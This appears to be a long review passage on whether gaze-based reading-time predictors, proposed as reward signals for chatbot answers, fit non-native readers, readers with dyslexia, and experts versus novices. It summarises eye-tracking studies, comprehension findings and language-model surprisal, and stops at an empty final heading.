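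In the stories that Säuberli and colleagues generated at different settings, lowering w tended to produce shorter and more common words but longer sentences. The teachers' versions of *Guardian* articles do not have this conflict between easier words and longer sentences. In GECO, only the non-native readers' fixations lengthened with sentence length, so one might expect them to gain less from such text. Relative to their usual times, they did gain slightly less here, 10 per cent against 13, although a difference this small could easily be chance. First-pass time would also miss much of the difficulty of a long sentence, because a reader who loses track of one usually goes back.

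These results are encouraging for advanced non-native readers. Nine of the 12 participants rated their English at C1 on the European scale, and three at C2, the highest level. Eight were native speakers of German, which is closely related to English. Berzak and Levy found that the most proficient of their non-native readers responded to word rarity much as native readers did. A native predictor should therefore suit people at this level fairly well, and a successful test on them is only weak evidence that it would suit someone in their second year of English.

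### Learners below the advanced level

*CELER* includes readers from beginner to advanced. As scores on the English test fell, the effect of word rarity grew at first, then levelled off or shrank among the least proficient readers, who also made shorter fixations on average. Berzak and Levy suspect that people begin to skim when business news is far beyond their level, which weakens their response to every property of a word.

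If a beginner gives up on a hard answer and skims the rest, the recorded reading times will be short, and a system that treats short times as a sign of ease will favour an answer that was too hard for the reader. Averaging the beginner's times with those of other learners would also hide some of the difficulty the others had. A comprehension question after each text would reveal the problem, but a gaze predictor has no way to use the reader's response.

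In *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background*, Norkina, Chernova and colleagues (2025) recorded less advanced learners reading material closer to their level. They compared 40 native speakers of Russian with 41 Chinese-speaking learners whose Russian ranged from A2 (roughly elementary) to B2 (upper intermediate). The 90 sentences used only words from intermediate vocabulary lists. To measure how predictable each word was, the team had at least 30 people guess it from the words before it.

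Native readers tended to skip words that were easy to guess from context, but the learners did not. Predictability affected the learners only later, by reducing the time they spent rereading. Rare words increased rereading for the learners but not for the native readers. A predictor trained on native first-pass times would therefore learn an immediate effect of predictability that these learners do not show, and would not capture their extra rereading of rare words.

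Long words slowed the learners' first-pass reading most in their early years of study. Norkina and colleagues attribute this to the learners adapting to an alphabet and to words built from several parts, both unfamiliar from Chinese. A learner's sensitivity to word length may therefore change within a few years.

However, the researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than 70 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, which removed ten of the 41 learners. This is a sensible way to make sure that people were reading for meaning, but it also leaves out the weakest readers, who struggled to understand the text.

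Some evidence suggests that first-pass time is the wrong measure for following learners' progress. *ECEM 2017* (2017), a collection of conference abstracts, includes a study that tested 31 Mandarin and Cantonese speakers at the beginning and end of a six-month intensive English course and found that total reading time and regressions changed most. Säuberli and colleagues chose first-pass time partly because their model could predict it much better than a measure that includes rereading, but it may be less useful for learners.

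### Cognates and idioms

Treating non-native readers as a single group hides the effect of their first languages. Cognates are words with the same meaning and a similar form in two languages, such as English "apple" and Dutch "appel". Cop and colleagues review experiments in which bilinguals recognised cognates faster than other words, including in sentences, and the benefit was usually larger in the second language. A Dutch reader gets this help with "apple" but not with "peach" ("perzik" in Dutch). Native English readers' eye movements do not show this advantage.

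Many words that English speakers find formal resemble common Spanish words. A native reader will probably get through "put up with" more easily than "tolerate", because its words are short and common and "with" is easy to predict after "put up". A Spanish speaker may find "tolerate" easier because Spanish has "tolerar". A Chinese speaker has no such help and may know neither expression. If this is right, training a predictor on a mixture of non-native readers would not solve the problem, because it would average over readers who find different words difficult.

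The existing results neither confirm nor exclude such reversals. Berzak and Levy found broadly the same patterns for all five first languages in their sample. They also noticed possible differences in how strongly each group responded to word frequency and length, but left them for later work. Portuguese and Spanish share much of the vocabulary that English took from Latin and French, while Arabic, Chinese and Japanese share far less. Marking the cognates in *CELER* and comparing the groups' reading times on them would directly test for reversals. Norkina and colleagues could not have observed the effect in their readers, because Chinese and Russian share almost no cognates.

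Idioms pose a different problem, because their words can be easy while the meaning is not. In Säuberli and colleagues' story about the woman who comes second, the version steered towards easy reading has her "fall just short of the top spot". Every word in that phrase is short and common. A learner who doesn't know the expression might reread it, and the difficulty would then show up in total reading time. But the learner might instead picture a fall and read on at normal speed, and then no eye-movement measure would show the misunderstanding. The word "perpetual" in the harder version would give a Spanish speaker, who knows "perpetuo", less trouble than predicted. None of these studies measured idioms separately, and none of the 12 non-native readers in Säuberli and colleagues' experiment was a native speaker of a Romance language.

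## Readers with dyslexia

A reader with dyslexia may need time to recognise a printed word they have used since childhood, while someone who learned English late may stop at the same word because it is new to them. The International Dyslexia Association revised its definition of dyslexia in October 2025. *Operationalization, validation, and universalization of the 2025 IDA definition of dyslexia* quotes the new wording, which describes a specific learning disability "characterized by difficulties in word reading and/or spelling". The difficulties can affect accuracy, speed or both, and they vary with the writing system. The association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* lists poor comprehension as a secondary consequence, not a core feature.

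Specialists disagree about who has dyslexia. The association's earlier definition traced most cases to a problem with the sounds of language, whereas the new one calls such problems "common but not universal". In the United States, 34 states require schools to screen young children for dyslexia, and Education Week (2025) reported that the change could affect which children schools identify. There is still no agreed cut-off score. The National Center on Improving Literacy warns in *Reading the Room* (2026) against treating every struggling reader as dyslexic.

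Estimates of how common dyslexia is vary several-fold. *Visual and Oculomotor Function in Developmental Dyslexia* (Martinez-Perez, Oliveira and Baltazar, 2026) puts it at 3 to 6 per cent of schoolchildren, while *Individuals with dyslexia use a different visual sampling strategy to read text* (Franzen, Stark and Johnson, 2021) cites a range of 5 to 20 per cent of the population. Different cut-offs for reading skill could alone produce much of this spread. If reading skill follows a bell curve, 2.3 per cent of people score more than two standard deviations below the average and 6.7 per cent score more than one and a half below it. Martinez-Perez and colleagues pooled studies that used each of these cut-offs, and another that included anyone in the slowest tenth of readers. The "dyslexic readers" in one laboratory may therefore have much milder difficulties than those in another, and a gaze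 predictor trained on one group would learn something different from a predictor trained on the other.

### How the eyes move

Fluent readers usually aim their gaze near the middle of a word, while readers with dyslexia tend to land closer to its beginning. *A similar correction mechanism in slow and fluent readers* describes German recordings in which readers with dyslexia landed on the second letter of words with four to seven letters, and fluent readers on the third. After landing, readers with dyslexia stay longer, move on with a shorter saccade that may end inside the same word, and skip fewer of the words that follow.

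Franzen and colleagues measured this pattern in 35 adults with dyslexia and 32 without, who read English texts of about 150 words. Those with dyslexia averaged 171 words a minute and the others 255, but both groups answered the questions about equally well. The next table compares these results with averages that Martinez-Perez and colleagues calculated from earlier studies, mostly of children. The effect size g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

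| Measure | Pooled difference for readers with dyslexia (Martinez-Perez and colleagues) | Size of the difference, g (Franzen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 21.7 more (7 studies) | 1.27 (per word) |
| Average fixation | 90 ms longer (11 studies) | 1.07 |
| Length of saccades | 0.57 degrees shorter (12 studies) | 1.15 |
| Number of regressions | 10.2 more (4 studies) | 0.82 |
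| Share of eye movements that are regressions | 9.3 percentage points higher (2 studies) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| First-pass reading time per word | – | 1.57 |
| Words skipped on the first pass | – | 0.40 (fewer) |

The direction of these differences is more certain than their size. The figure of 21.7 extra fixations, for example, depends on how long the texts were, and results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Martinez-Perez and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on eye movements as low. Their pooled difference is 90 ms per fixation, about four times the 22 ms difference between the medians of Franzen and colleagues' two groups. Franzen and colleagues' effect sizes also look more precise than they are, because the margins of error were calculated as if the 601 readings came from 601 people rather than 67.

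Adults with dyslexia made more regressions (backward eye movements) than other adults in Franzen and colleagues' study, but only because they made more eye movements of every kind. Any one movement was equally likely to go backwards in both groups. Among the Italian children in *The eye-voice lead during oral reading in developmental dyslexia*, regressions made up 27.7 per cent of movements for those with dyslexia and 15.1 per cent for the rest. A system that counts regressions would register extra difficulty in both studies, while one that uses their share of all movements would register it only in the second.

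### Long words and rare words

Long words slow readers with dyslexia more than they slow other readers, so the two groups differ in their sensitivity to word length as well as in speed. Rossier-Bisaillon, Robidoux and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Eye Movement Profile of Dyslexic Readers*, had ten adults with dyslexia and 14 without read a French diagnostic text aloud. The text, *L'Alouette*, is grammatical but meaningless, so readers cannot guess its words from context. The researchers estimated that doubling the length of a medium-frequency word added about 93 ms to reading time for adults without dyslexia and 125 ms for those with it. This gap of about 30 ms widened to about 50 ms for the rarest words and was too small to detect for the most common ones.

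Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reader recognises a word either by retrieving it whole from memory or by sounding it out piece by piece. Sounding out takes longer with every added letter, and people with dyslexia seem to depend on it more, especially for words they have rarely seen in print.

Word frequency had a less consistent effect. It changed the reading times of people with dyslexia more than those of controls, but only for long words. Controls skipped common words more often than rare ones, while readers with dyslexia showed no reliable tendency to do so. Because frequency had a larger effect on dyslexic readers' reading times but a smaller effect on their skipping, a single "dyslexic" adjustment could not correct both of these outputs in GazeReward's larger predictor.

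### Regular spellings and English

Italian, Spanish and German, unlike English, spell most sounds consistently. People with dyslexia read regular spellings slowly but with fairly few errors, as *The Clock Counts* explains, whereas in English they also misread many words. *Orthographic depth and developmental dyslexia* (Carioti, Masia and colleagues, 2021) pooled 79 articles and found that children with dyslexia were 1.53 standard deviations less accurate than their peers at reading words in regular spellings, and 2.38 less accurate in irregular ones. They were also slower by about 1.5 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between spelling systems. However, only seven of the 19 results on reading time came from regular spellings, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

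In the Italian recordings, the children with dyslexia took twice as long to read the text as the others. They made 1.8 times as many fixations, and each lasted about 1.1 times as long, though the difference in duration was not significant. Nearly all the extra time came from the additional fixations, as we would expect if they were reading words piece by piece. Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues cite evidence that word length affects reading more in languages with regular spelling than in those with irregular spelling. A penalty for long words that a model learned from Italian readers could therefore be too strong for English.

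Misreading a word, like misunderstanding an idiom, may not affect reading times. Someone who reads "causal" as "casual" may notice the error a sentence later or not at all. Readers make more of these errors in English than in Italian, so short reading times are weaker evidence of correct reading in English.

### Why slow decoding is the likelier cause

The best evidence that poor eye control does not cause the long reading times comes from comparing children with dyslexia to younger children who read at the same level. In *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, forward fixations averaged 288 ms for children with dyslexia, 282 ms for children matched on reading level and 245 ms for children of their own age. Saccade length and the number of fixations followed the same pattern. The eye movements of children with dyslexia thus resembled those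 of ordinary readers at an earlier stage. Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues add that the unusual movements disappear in tasks without language. If poor eye control did cause the long reading times, they would reveal little about the text, and rewriting it would not help.

Martinez-Perez and colleagues disagree, arguing that immature eye control contributes independently. They cite experiments in which people with dyslexia moved their eyes unusually even when there was nothing to read. *Effects of word length and word frequency* also favours a fault in eye control, while acknowledging that Hyönä and Olson drew the opposite conclusion from their data. Franzen and colleagues offer some support for a mixed view. In their study, readers with dyslexia made about one steep upward or downward eye movement per text, more than twice as many as controls, which suggests that they lost their place more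 often. But one such movement in 150 words cannot explain why they read a third fewer words per minute. Some people with dyslexia may well have trouble controlling their eyes, though slow decoding accounts for much more of the group's reading time.

### Rello's experiments with easier words

The decoding explanation predicts that readers with dyslexia will speed up if a writer replaces the difficult words. Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2013), in *Frequent Words Improve Readability and Short Words Improve Understandability*, tested this with 23 Spanish speakers who had a diagnosis and 23 who did not. The participants were 13 to 37 years old. In one experiment the researchers swapped nouns for commoner or rarer synonyms, and in the other for shorter or longer ones. The results for the readers with dyslexia were as follows:

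| | Rare or frequent synonyms | Long or short synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Two news reports of 93 words | Two mystery stories of 33 words |
| Nouns changed in each text | 15 | 6 |
| Example | *morada* or *casa* ("house") | *apartamento* or *piso* ("flat") |
| Reading time with harder words (s) | 53.4 | 21.2 |
| Reading time with easier words (s) | 42.0 | 13.7 |
| Comprehension score | No significant change | 65.9 per cent with long words, 88.6 with short |

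Frequent words cut reading time by about a fifth but did not change comprehension. A system trained only on the eye-tracking data would have counted this as the same kind of success as the second experiment, in which readers also understood more. Rello and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which reading ease was a guide to comprehension for people without dyslexia but not for people with it. *Graphical Schemes May Improve Readability but Not Understandability for People with Dyslexia* (Rello, Saggion and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar split when diagrams accompany a text. If these results hold, reading ease is a worse substitute for comprehension in readers with dyslexia, for whom reading takes the most effort.

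These findings need to be replicated first, because the comprehension result rests on very little data. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with a single question put to 22 people. With short words, 18 would have answered correctly, three partly correctly and one wrongly, compared with ten, nine and three with long words. The long words were also about 59 times rarer than the short ones, so rarity may partly explain the lower comprehension. Some participants also found one of the two stories harder because of its unusual word order, which was unrelated to word length.

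Rello and colleagues describe the ideal as the fixations and reading times of people without dyslexia reading the easiest texts, and count any change in that direction as an improvement. *The Myth of Normal Reading* argues against using one kind of reading as a standard for everyone. The objection has some force here, since the adults with dyslexia in Franzen and colleagues' study understood the texts about as well as the controls did while moving their eyes very differently. They needed the extra reading time to understand the texts, so a reward that shortens it helps only if they still understand what they read.

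In a follow-up, Rello and colleagues compared replacing difficult words with offering simpler synonyms when the reader asked for them. Offering them worked better.

### Would readers with dyslexia prefer different texts?

Rello and colleagues stress in their abstract that easier words had no significant effect on the control group, but this does not establish a difference between the groups. The controls' gains in reading time narrowly missed significance in both experiments (p = 0.077 for frequent words and 0.058 for short ones), and the researchers report no test of whether one group gained more than the other. Easier words most likely helped both groups, and readers with dyslexia somewhat more. *Eye-Movements in a Text Reading Task* compared silent reading speed on two texts in children with dyslexia, children born preterm and typical readers. The children with dyslexia were slower, but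 there was no sign that the groups differed in which text they read faster. Two texts are too few to rule out such differences.

An order difference requires the sensitivities to change relative to each other. Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues' estimates for words of average length and frequency allow a rough calculation. For controls, making a word ten times as common saved about 45 ms, and doubling its length cost 93 ms. A word twice as long as its synonym would have to be this many times as common to take no longer to read:

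10^(93/45) ≈ 120

For readers with dyslexia, a longer word would have to be about 600 times as common as its shorter synonym to be read as quickly, if its length adds 125 ms and frequency saves them as much time as it saves other readers. The two groups would therefore differ over which word is faster to read only when the longer word is between 120 and 600 times as common. Such pairs must be scarce, because Rello and colleagues could not find any long Spanish words that were more common than their short synonyms. The exact limits mean little because the estimates come from reading aloud, where long words take more time partly because they take longer to say. But for choices between single words, a signal from ordinary readers should usually favour the word that is also easier for readers with dyslexia.

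Irregular spelling is a likelier source of disagreement. In *The challenges people face with dyslexia*, the charity Scope advises writers to choose short words but avoid those with silent letters, such as "numb". A predictor that relies mainly on word length and frequency is unlikely to mark "numb" as difficult, but someone who sounds words out may find it harder than a longer word with regular spelling. Scope's page is advice rather than evidence, and none of the experiments above compared short irregular words with long regular ones.

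Readers with dyslexia and non-native readers may also differ in how they use context. Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues cite studies in which adults with dyslexia compensated for slow decoding by relying more on sentence context and prior knowledge. Berzak and Levy found roughly the opposite among non-native readers, for whom a word's rarity mattered more than its predictability. A team that averaged data from both groups as "struggling readers" could obscure what each group needs.

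In *Eye Movements of French Dyslexic Adults While Reading Texts*, French readers read a newspaper-style article. The controls went back more often to common words, and the readers with dyslexia to long ones. The effect of penalising regressions would therefore depend on whose recordings a system used, as with GECO's bilinguals. But the text measures explained less than a tenth of the variation in either group, so the effect on whole answers might be slight.

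### What CopCo can add

Counting disagreements directly requires readers with and without dyslexia to read the same ordinary texts. The Copenhagen Corpus (CopCo) comes close to this. *The Copenhagen Corpus of Eye Tracking Recordings from Natural Reading* (Hollenstein, Barrett and Björnsdóttir, 2022) presents the first release, in which 22 people read Danish speeches. Later releases added more readers and some Wikipedia articles. *Fixation Sequences as Time Series* (2026) counts 58 people: 22 native speakers without a dyslexia diagnosis, 19 with one and 17 non-native readers. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of such datasets, gives a total of 57, with the same number of readers with dyslexia. It also lists a Czech corpus of 70 children, some with dyslexia, who read aloud. CopCo is the better guide to how English readers might differ, because Carioti and colleagues' classification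 places Danish near English in spelling irregularity.

Participants in CopCo read as many texts as their speed allowed, so the slowest readers supplied the fewest words. They will have the least influence on a predictor trained on all the recorded words together. At the speeds in Franzen and colleagues' study, an average reader with dyslexia would supply about two-thirds as many words per hour as a control.

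Reich and colleagues used the corpus in *Reading Does Not Equal Reading* (2024) to compare the three groups and simulate their eye movements. Simulation is a step towards a signal for readers with dyslexia, but a realistic simulation is not enough for a reward, because a model could reproduce the group's longer fixations and shorter saccades on every text and still rank two texts as other readers would. Comparing two predictors, one trained on the 19 readers with dyslexia and one on the 22 without, would be more useful, and GECO and CELER allow this kind of comparison for non-native readers. *Eyettention II* could supply both predictors if its developers labelled each recording with the reader's group, an extension they leave to future work.

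### Fonts, spacing and lists

Typefaces designed for people with dyslexia, such as OpenDyslexic, have wider spacing and distinctive letter shapes. Franzen and colleagues set half of their texts in OpenDyslexic and half in Times New Roman. The font made no significant difference to reading time in either group. The estimated difference was about one second per text (95 per cent interval −0.7 to 2.9 seconds), while readers with dyslexia needed more than 50 seconds for a text. The researchers cite three earlier studies that also found that such fonts did not speed up reading.

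The evidence that spacing helps readers with dyslexia is stronger than the evidence that letter shape does. Zorzi and colleagues reported in 2012 that extra-wide letter spacing improved the reading of Italian and French children with dyslexia. OpenDyslexic is more widely spaced than Times New Roman, so the adults' results suggest the benefit may not extend to every age or amount of spacing. Rello and colleagues followed published advice by limiting lines to 62 characters and using 20-point Arial on a cream background. Every participant saw the same layout, so their experiments could not test whether it helped.

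A language model's output determines whether an answer is one block of text or a list, though not the font or the width of the screen. Each list item begins a new line, and the first fixation on a line is longer than average, by 32 ms for readers with dyslexia and 14 ms for others in Franzen and colleagues' data. Ten extra lines would therefore add about a third of a second for readers with dyslexia, which is negligible. Losing one's place could matter more. Most of the steep jumps that readers with dyslexia made went straight down, presumably to the next line, and white space between list items might prevent some of these slips. But lists often leave out words such as "because", which may make them harder for a reader who depends on context to recognise words. Franzen and colleagues did not vary line length or use lists, so their results cannot show whether lists help or hinder readers with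 dyslexia.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded people with dyslexia reading chatbot answers, either with eye tracking or by timing their reading. A gaze predictor could not replace such recordings, because the readers whose data it was trained on saw each passage in only one layout.

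## Experts and novices

Of all the differences between readers, subject knowledge is the most likely to change which of two answers is better. An explanation that a beginner needs may waste an expert's time, or even leave the expert understanding less than a bare statement would have. By contrast, non-native readers and readers with dyslexia mostly need easier words, which seldom seem to hurt other readers.

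### Texts that spell out their links

Cohesion is how explicitly a text states the links between its ideas. "The valve leaked. The pressure fell" has little cohesion, because the reader has to work out that the leak caused the fall. "The pressure fell because the valve leaked" states the link. Writers can raise cohesion between sentences by replacing pronouns with nouns, using one name for each thing and adding words such as "because". Across a whole text, they can add headings, state the theme of each part and supply background knowledge that the original left out.

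In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), McNamara, Kintsch, Songer and Kintsch tested whether such changes help everyone. In their first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and a clear overall structure and fuller explanation both improved comprehension. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote four versions of a text on heart disease. The links between sentences were either explicit or not, and so was the structure of the whole text. Each student read one version and then did several tasks:

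| Task | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|
| Recalling the text freely | Memory for the text |
| Answering questions whose answers the text stated | Memory for the text |
| Answering questions that required an inference | Understanding of the subject |
| Solving new problems | Understanding of the subject |
| Sorting key words into groups | Understanding of the subject |

Students who knew little about the subject did better with a cohesive text, while those who knew more did better with the least cohesive version, mainly on the inference questions, the problems and the sorting task. McNamara and colleagues argue that knowledgeable readers fill gaps in a text from memory, which ties the new material to what they already know. If the text fills every gap, they can read on without making the connection. Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) quotes their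 conclusion that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say".

A later experiment supports this explanation. Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, examined how well people explained a text to themselves as they read. The quality of their explanations correlated more strongly with comprehension when the links between neighbouring sentences were missing, even after the researchers controlled for how much each person knew about the topic. A correlation cannot prove that explaining caused the understanding, but it is what we would expect if filling gaps helps.

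The reversal does not hold for every knowledgeable reader. In 2007, O'Reilly and McNamara gave 143 college students either a high-cohesion or a low-cohesion text. Only knowledgeable students with weaker comprehension skills did better with the low-cohesion text. Knowledgeable students who were also skilled readers did better with the high-cohesion one, perhaps because they connect ideas whether or not they have to. A system that chose a version based only on a reader's knowledge of the subject would therefore sometimes choose the wrong one.

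The kind of understanding that benefits has also varied between experiments. In the 2007 experiment, knowledge and cohesion interacted only on questions about what the text stated, the type of question for which the 1996 experiment had found the weakest evidence of an interaction. In *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, McNamara, Ozuru and Floyd found the reversal when children read stories, whereas the 1996 text was about science. The 1996 experiment also had only a handful of students in each group, because it divided a few dozen among four versions of the text and two levels of knowledge.

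*Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* reports preliminary results in which prior knowledge had a strong effect on comprehension and cohesion had no overall effect. Cohesion could still help novices and hinder experts, because the average effect would be close to zero if the benefit and the harm were about equal. Only a comparison of cohesion's effect at different levels of knowledge can show whether the two groups need different texts.

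### Guidance that gets in the way

Research on teaching has found a similar reversal with many other kinds of help. Kalyuga and colleagues named it the expertise reversal effect. Guidance that helps novices becomes less useful as they learn, and can eventually hinder them. In an early experiment with trainee electricians, beginners learned more from circuit diagrams that included explanations, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagrams alone.

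The usual explanation involves working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. Novices have no stored knowledge to organise new material with, so guidance does some of the organising for them. Experts already have that knowledge, and comparing it with the guidance takes up working memory without teaching them anything. Motivation may contribute too. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* suggests that support can make a novice feel more competent but an expert feel less autonomous.

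According to Learning and the Brain, the most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), covers 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 people. Extra guidance improved learning by about 0.5 standard deviations for people who knew little about a subject and reduced it by about 0.4 for people who knew a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, an average novice would rise from the 50th percentile to the 69th, and an average expert would fall to about the 34th.

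These effects are large enough to matter when choosing between answers. However, most of the evidence comes from lessons in which people were trying to learn something and then took a test. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug's maximum dose may only want the number. An expert who skips an unnecessary explanation also loses less than a student who has to sit through one.

### Physics and biology students reading each other's textbooks

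The best evidence on how knowledge affects eye movements comes from the Potsdam Textbook Corpus (*PoTeC*; Jakobi, Kern and colleagues, 2024), which contains the eye movements of 43 biology and 32 physics students, all native speakers of German. Each student read six passages from university biology textbooks and six from physics textbooks. The passages averaged 158 words, and each fitted on one screen. After each passage, the students answered six four-option questions, three about what it said and three about the topic in general. They could not look back at the text.

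Because both groups read both sets of passages, each student acted as an expert in one field and a novice in the other. Škrjanec, Broy and Demberg (2023), in *Expert-adapted language models improve the fit to reading times*, report the scores:

| Correct answers (%) | Biology students | Physics students |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about biology | 75.7 | 60.6 |
| Questions about the biology passages | 52.7 | 38.5 |
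| General questions about physics | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Questions about the physics passages | 24.8 | 33.3 |

Each group did better than the other in its own field, but the gap in knowledge was modest. The "experts" included 28 students in their first semester, and the "novices" were studying a neighbouring science. Differences between a cardiologist and a patient should be much larger. The biology students also scored at about chance on the physics passages, so their reading times on those passages mostly reflect a failure to understand them.

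In *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) estimated that students reading in their own field spent 11 ms less on a word in first-pass reading time, 23 ms less in go-past time and 81 ms less in total reading time, so most of the difference came from rereading. Säuberli and colleagues' predictor learned only first-pass times and would have missed most of it. The smaller of GazeReward's predictors outputs total reading time, which reflects differences in knowledge much more than first-pass time does.

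Technical terms slowed everyone, but they slowed novices more. The coefficients that Škrjanec and Demberg report imply roughly these total reading times for words of the same length, frequency and position:

| Total reading time per word (ms) | Reading in own field | Reading in the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 450 | 498 |
| Technical term | 488 | 608 |
| Extra time for a technical term | 38 | 110 |

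A technical term added nearly three times as much reading time for novices as for experts. The true gap may be wider, because Škrjanec and Demberg removed reading times more than three standard deviations from a reader's average, and novices' longest pauses probably include some at terms they didn't know.

The same estimates suggest an order difference between passages. Let d be how much longer a biology passage would take per word than a physics passage for someone who knew both fields equally well. Then the two groups' times differ as follows:

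biology students: time on biology − time on physics = d − 81 ms

physics students: time on biology − time on physics = d + 81 ms

If d is between −81 and 81 ms, each group reads its own field's passages faster. Such a value seems likely because Jakobi and colleagues describe the two sets of passages as very similar in features such as word frequency. Anyone could calculate d from the public recordings. But a reward model compares two answers to the same question, and a biologist who reads biology faster than physics would not necessarily prefer a different biology answer than a physicist would.

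### Expected by whom?

What people expect depends on what they have read, so the same word can have a different surprisal for each reader. Suppose a sentence about blood clots contains "the left atrial appendage", a small pouch in the heart. After "left atrial", a cardiologist might give "appendage" a probability of 1/2 and a patient 1/4,096, so its surprisal is 1 bit for the cardiologist and 12 bits for the patient. Another sentence contains "the upper chambers of the heart quiver". If the cardiologist, expecting a technical verb, gives "quiver" a probability of 1/64 and the patient gives it 1/128, its surprisal is 6 bits for the cardiologist and 7 bits for the patient. The cardiologist therefore finds "appendage" more predictable than "quiver", while the patient finds it less predictable.

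When researchers calculate surprisal with a language model, the text used to train the model stands in for a reader's history. In the 2023 study, Škrjanec and colleagues further trained one copy of a German GPT-2 on 8.4 million words of Wikipedia articles about biology and another on 5.8 million words about physics. They measured each model's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of its average surprisal. A perplexity of 16 means that, on average, the text is as hard to predict as an even choice among 16 options.

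| Perplexity | General model | Biology model | Physics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology passages in PoTeC | 27.2 | 25.9 | 31.7 |
| Physics passages in PoTeC | 24.4 | 26.4 | 21.0 |
| Excerpts from biology master's theses | 55.8 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Excerpts from physics master's theses | 66.2 | 29.1 | 22.3 |

The physics passages are more predictable than the biology passages under the general model, but slightly less predictable under the biology model. A system that used surprisal to measure ease could therefore rank the texts differently depending on which model it used, even with the same definition of surprisal.

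Škrjanec and colleagues tested whether the adapted models also represented people better by assigning each student the surprisal values from the model for that student's field. These values correlated at 0.97 with the general model's, so the general values accounted for about 94 per cent of their variation. They isolated the remaining 6 per cent and added it to a regression that already contained the general surprisal. It improved predictions of both first-pass and total reading times, and it mattered most when experts read technical terms from their own field. The students' expertise still affected reading times after this adjustment, so the adapted models had captured only part of what the students knew.

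An adapted model might help because it describes the text better or because it describes the reader better. To separate these reasons, the 2026 study by Škrjanec and Demberg compared a general model with adapted models assigned in two ways. The first comparison used the biology model's surprisal values for everyone who read a biology passage. The second used the biology model's values for every passage that biology students read, including those on physics. The next table shows how much each choice improved the fit to the recorded reading times, measured as a gain in log-likelihood (the log of how probable the recorded times are under the regression model).

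| Surprisal from | First-pass reading time | Go-past time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general model | 77.2 | 110.6 | 141.3 |
| The model for the text's field | 83.6 | 114.5 | 145.4 |
| The model for the reader's field | 85.8 | 154.6 | 175.8 |

Matching the model to the reader rather than to the text clearly improved predictions of go-past and total reading time, but made no detectable difference for first-pass time. As with the raw reading times, the effect of the reader's knowledge appears mainly when the eyes go back. The improvement is statistically reliable, but the gain of 30 for total reading time is spread over about 126,000 recorded times, so the prediction for any one word barely improves.

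More training on a field did not always make the models fit students' reading better. The fit to total reading time was best after 4,096 training steps with one method and about 1,024 with another. With the second method, the fit then worsened even though the models kept getting better at predicting text in their field. The students had read plenty besides physics or biology, so a model that had specialised too far no longer resembled them.

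A similar problem affects very large language models. Škrjanec and Demberg cite evidence that surprisal from the largest models predicts human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, although researchers disagree about this. "Appendage" may be as predictable to a model trained on textbooks from every field as it is to a cardiologist, and "quark" as predictable as it is to a physicist, but no person has read so widely. If a developer used such a model's surprisal to choose easy wording, technical terms would probably look easier than they are for most people.

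How well surprisal predicts a person's reading times depends on more than their knowledge of the field. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) relates surprisal to readers' scores on cognitive tests. According to Škrjanec and Demberg's summary, surprisal predicted reading times more accurately for people with lower scores, and people with higher scores may be less sensitive to how predictable a word is.

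### Two answers to a medical question

Suppose someone asks why people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, take drugs that prevent clotting. A chatbot could give either of these invented answers:

*Terse:* Atrial fibrillation promotes thrombus formation in the left atrial appendage. Anticoagulation reduces the risk of cardioembolic stroke.

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of squeezing, so blood can pool and clot. If a clot travels to the brain, it can block an artery and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants make clots less likely to form.

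The terse answer has 17 words, seven of them technical if "stroke" counts as a common word. The explained answer has 42 words, of which three are technical if "artery" is also common. A rough estimate of the reading times can come from PoTeC, by giving a specialist the times of students reading in their own field and a newcomer the times of students reading outside it:

| | Specialist | Newcomer |
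|---|---|---|
| Time per word, terse (ms) | 466 | 543 |
| Time per word, explained (ms) | 453 | 506 |
| Time for the whole answer, terse (s) | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Time for the whole answer, explained (s) | 19.0 | 21.2 |

On these figures, both readers read the explained answer faster per word but finish the terse one sooner. Which answer a system favours therefore depends on whether it uses time per word or time for the whole answer, but not on which reader it measures.

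Real patients and cardiologists could still disagree, because they differ far more than the students did. The newcomer would finish the explained answer first only if each technical term took more than about 3.6 seconds to read. A patient who keeps going back to "cardioembolic" to work it out might take that long, but one who gives up on the terse answer would finish it quickly. The specialist would read the terse answer faster per word only if technical terms took no longer than common ones. Technical terms took the students longer even in their own field, but they might not for a cardiologist who sees "atrial fibrillation" every day.

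The two readers are much more likely to differ in what they get from the answers. The patient may learn almost nothing from the terse answer, because "thrombus" and "appendage" explain the problem only to someone who knows what they are. The specialist loses nothing by reading it and can use the time saved to ask a follow-up question. The cohesion experiments suggest that a specialist studying a less familiar condition might even understand it better by filling in the missing steps themselves.

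Experts' reading behaviour can also contain information that novices' behaviour lacks. Škrjanec and Demberg cite work by van Moort and colleagues in which people made more regressions when a text contradicted what they already knew. If the explained answer wrongly claimed that anticoagulants dissolve existing clots, a cardiologist would probably stop and look back, while most patients would keep reading. A system that rewarded short reading times would penalise the mistake only if it had learned from the cardiologist. A gaze predictor trained on accurate textbooks could not learn this reaction to errors from either reader.

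### Better learning without faster reading

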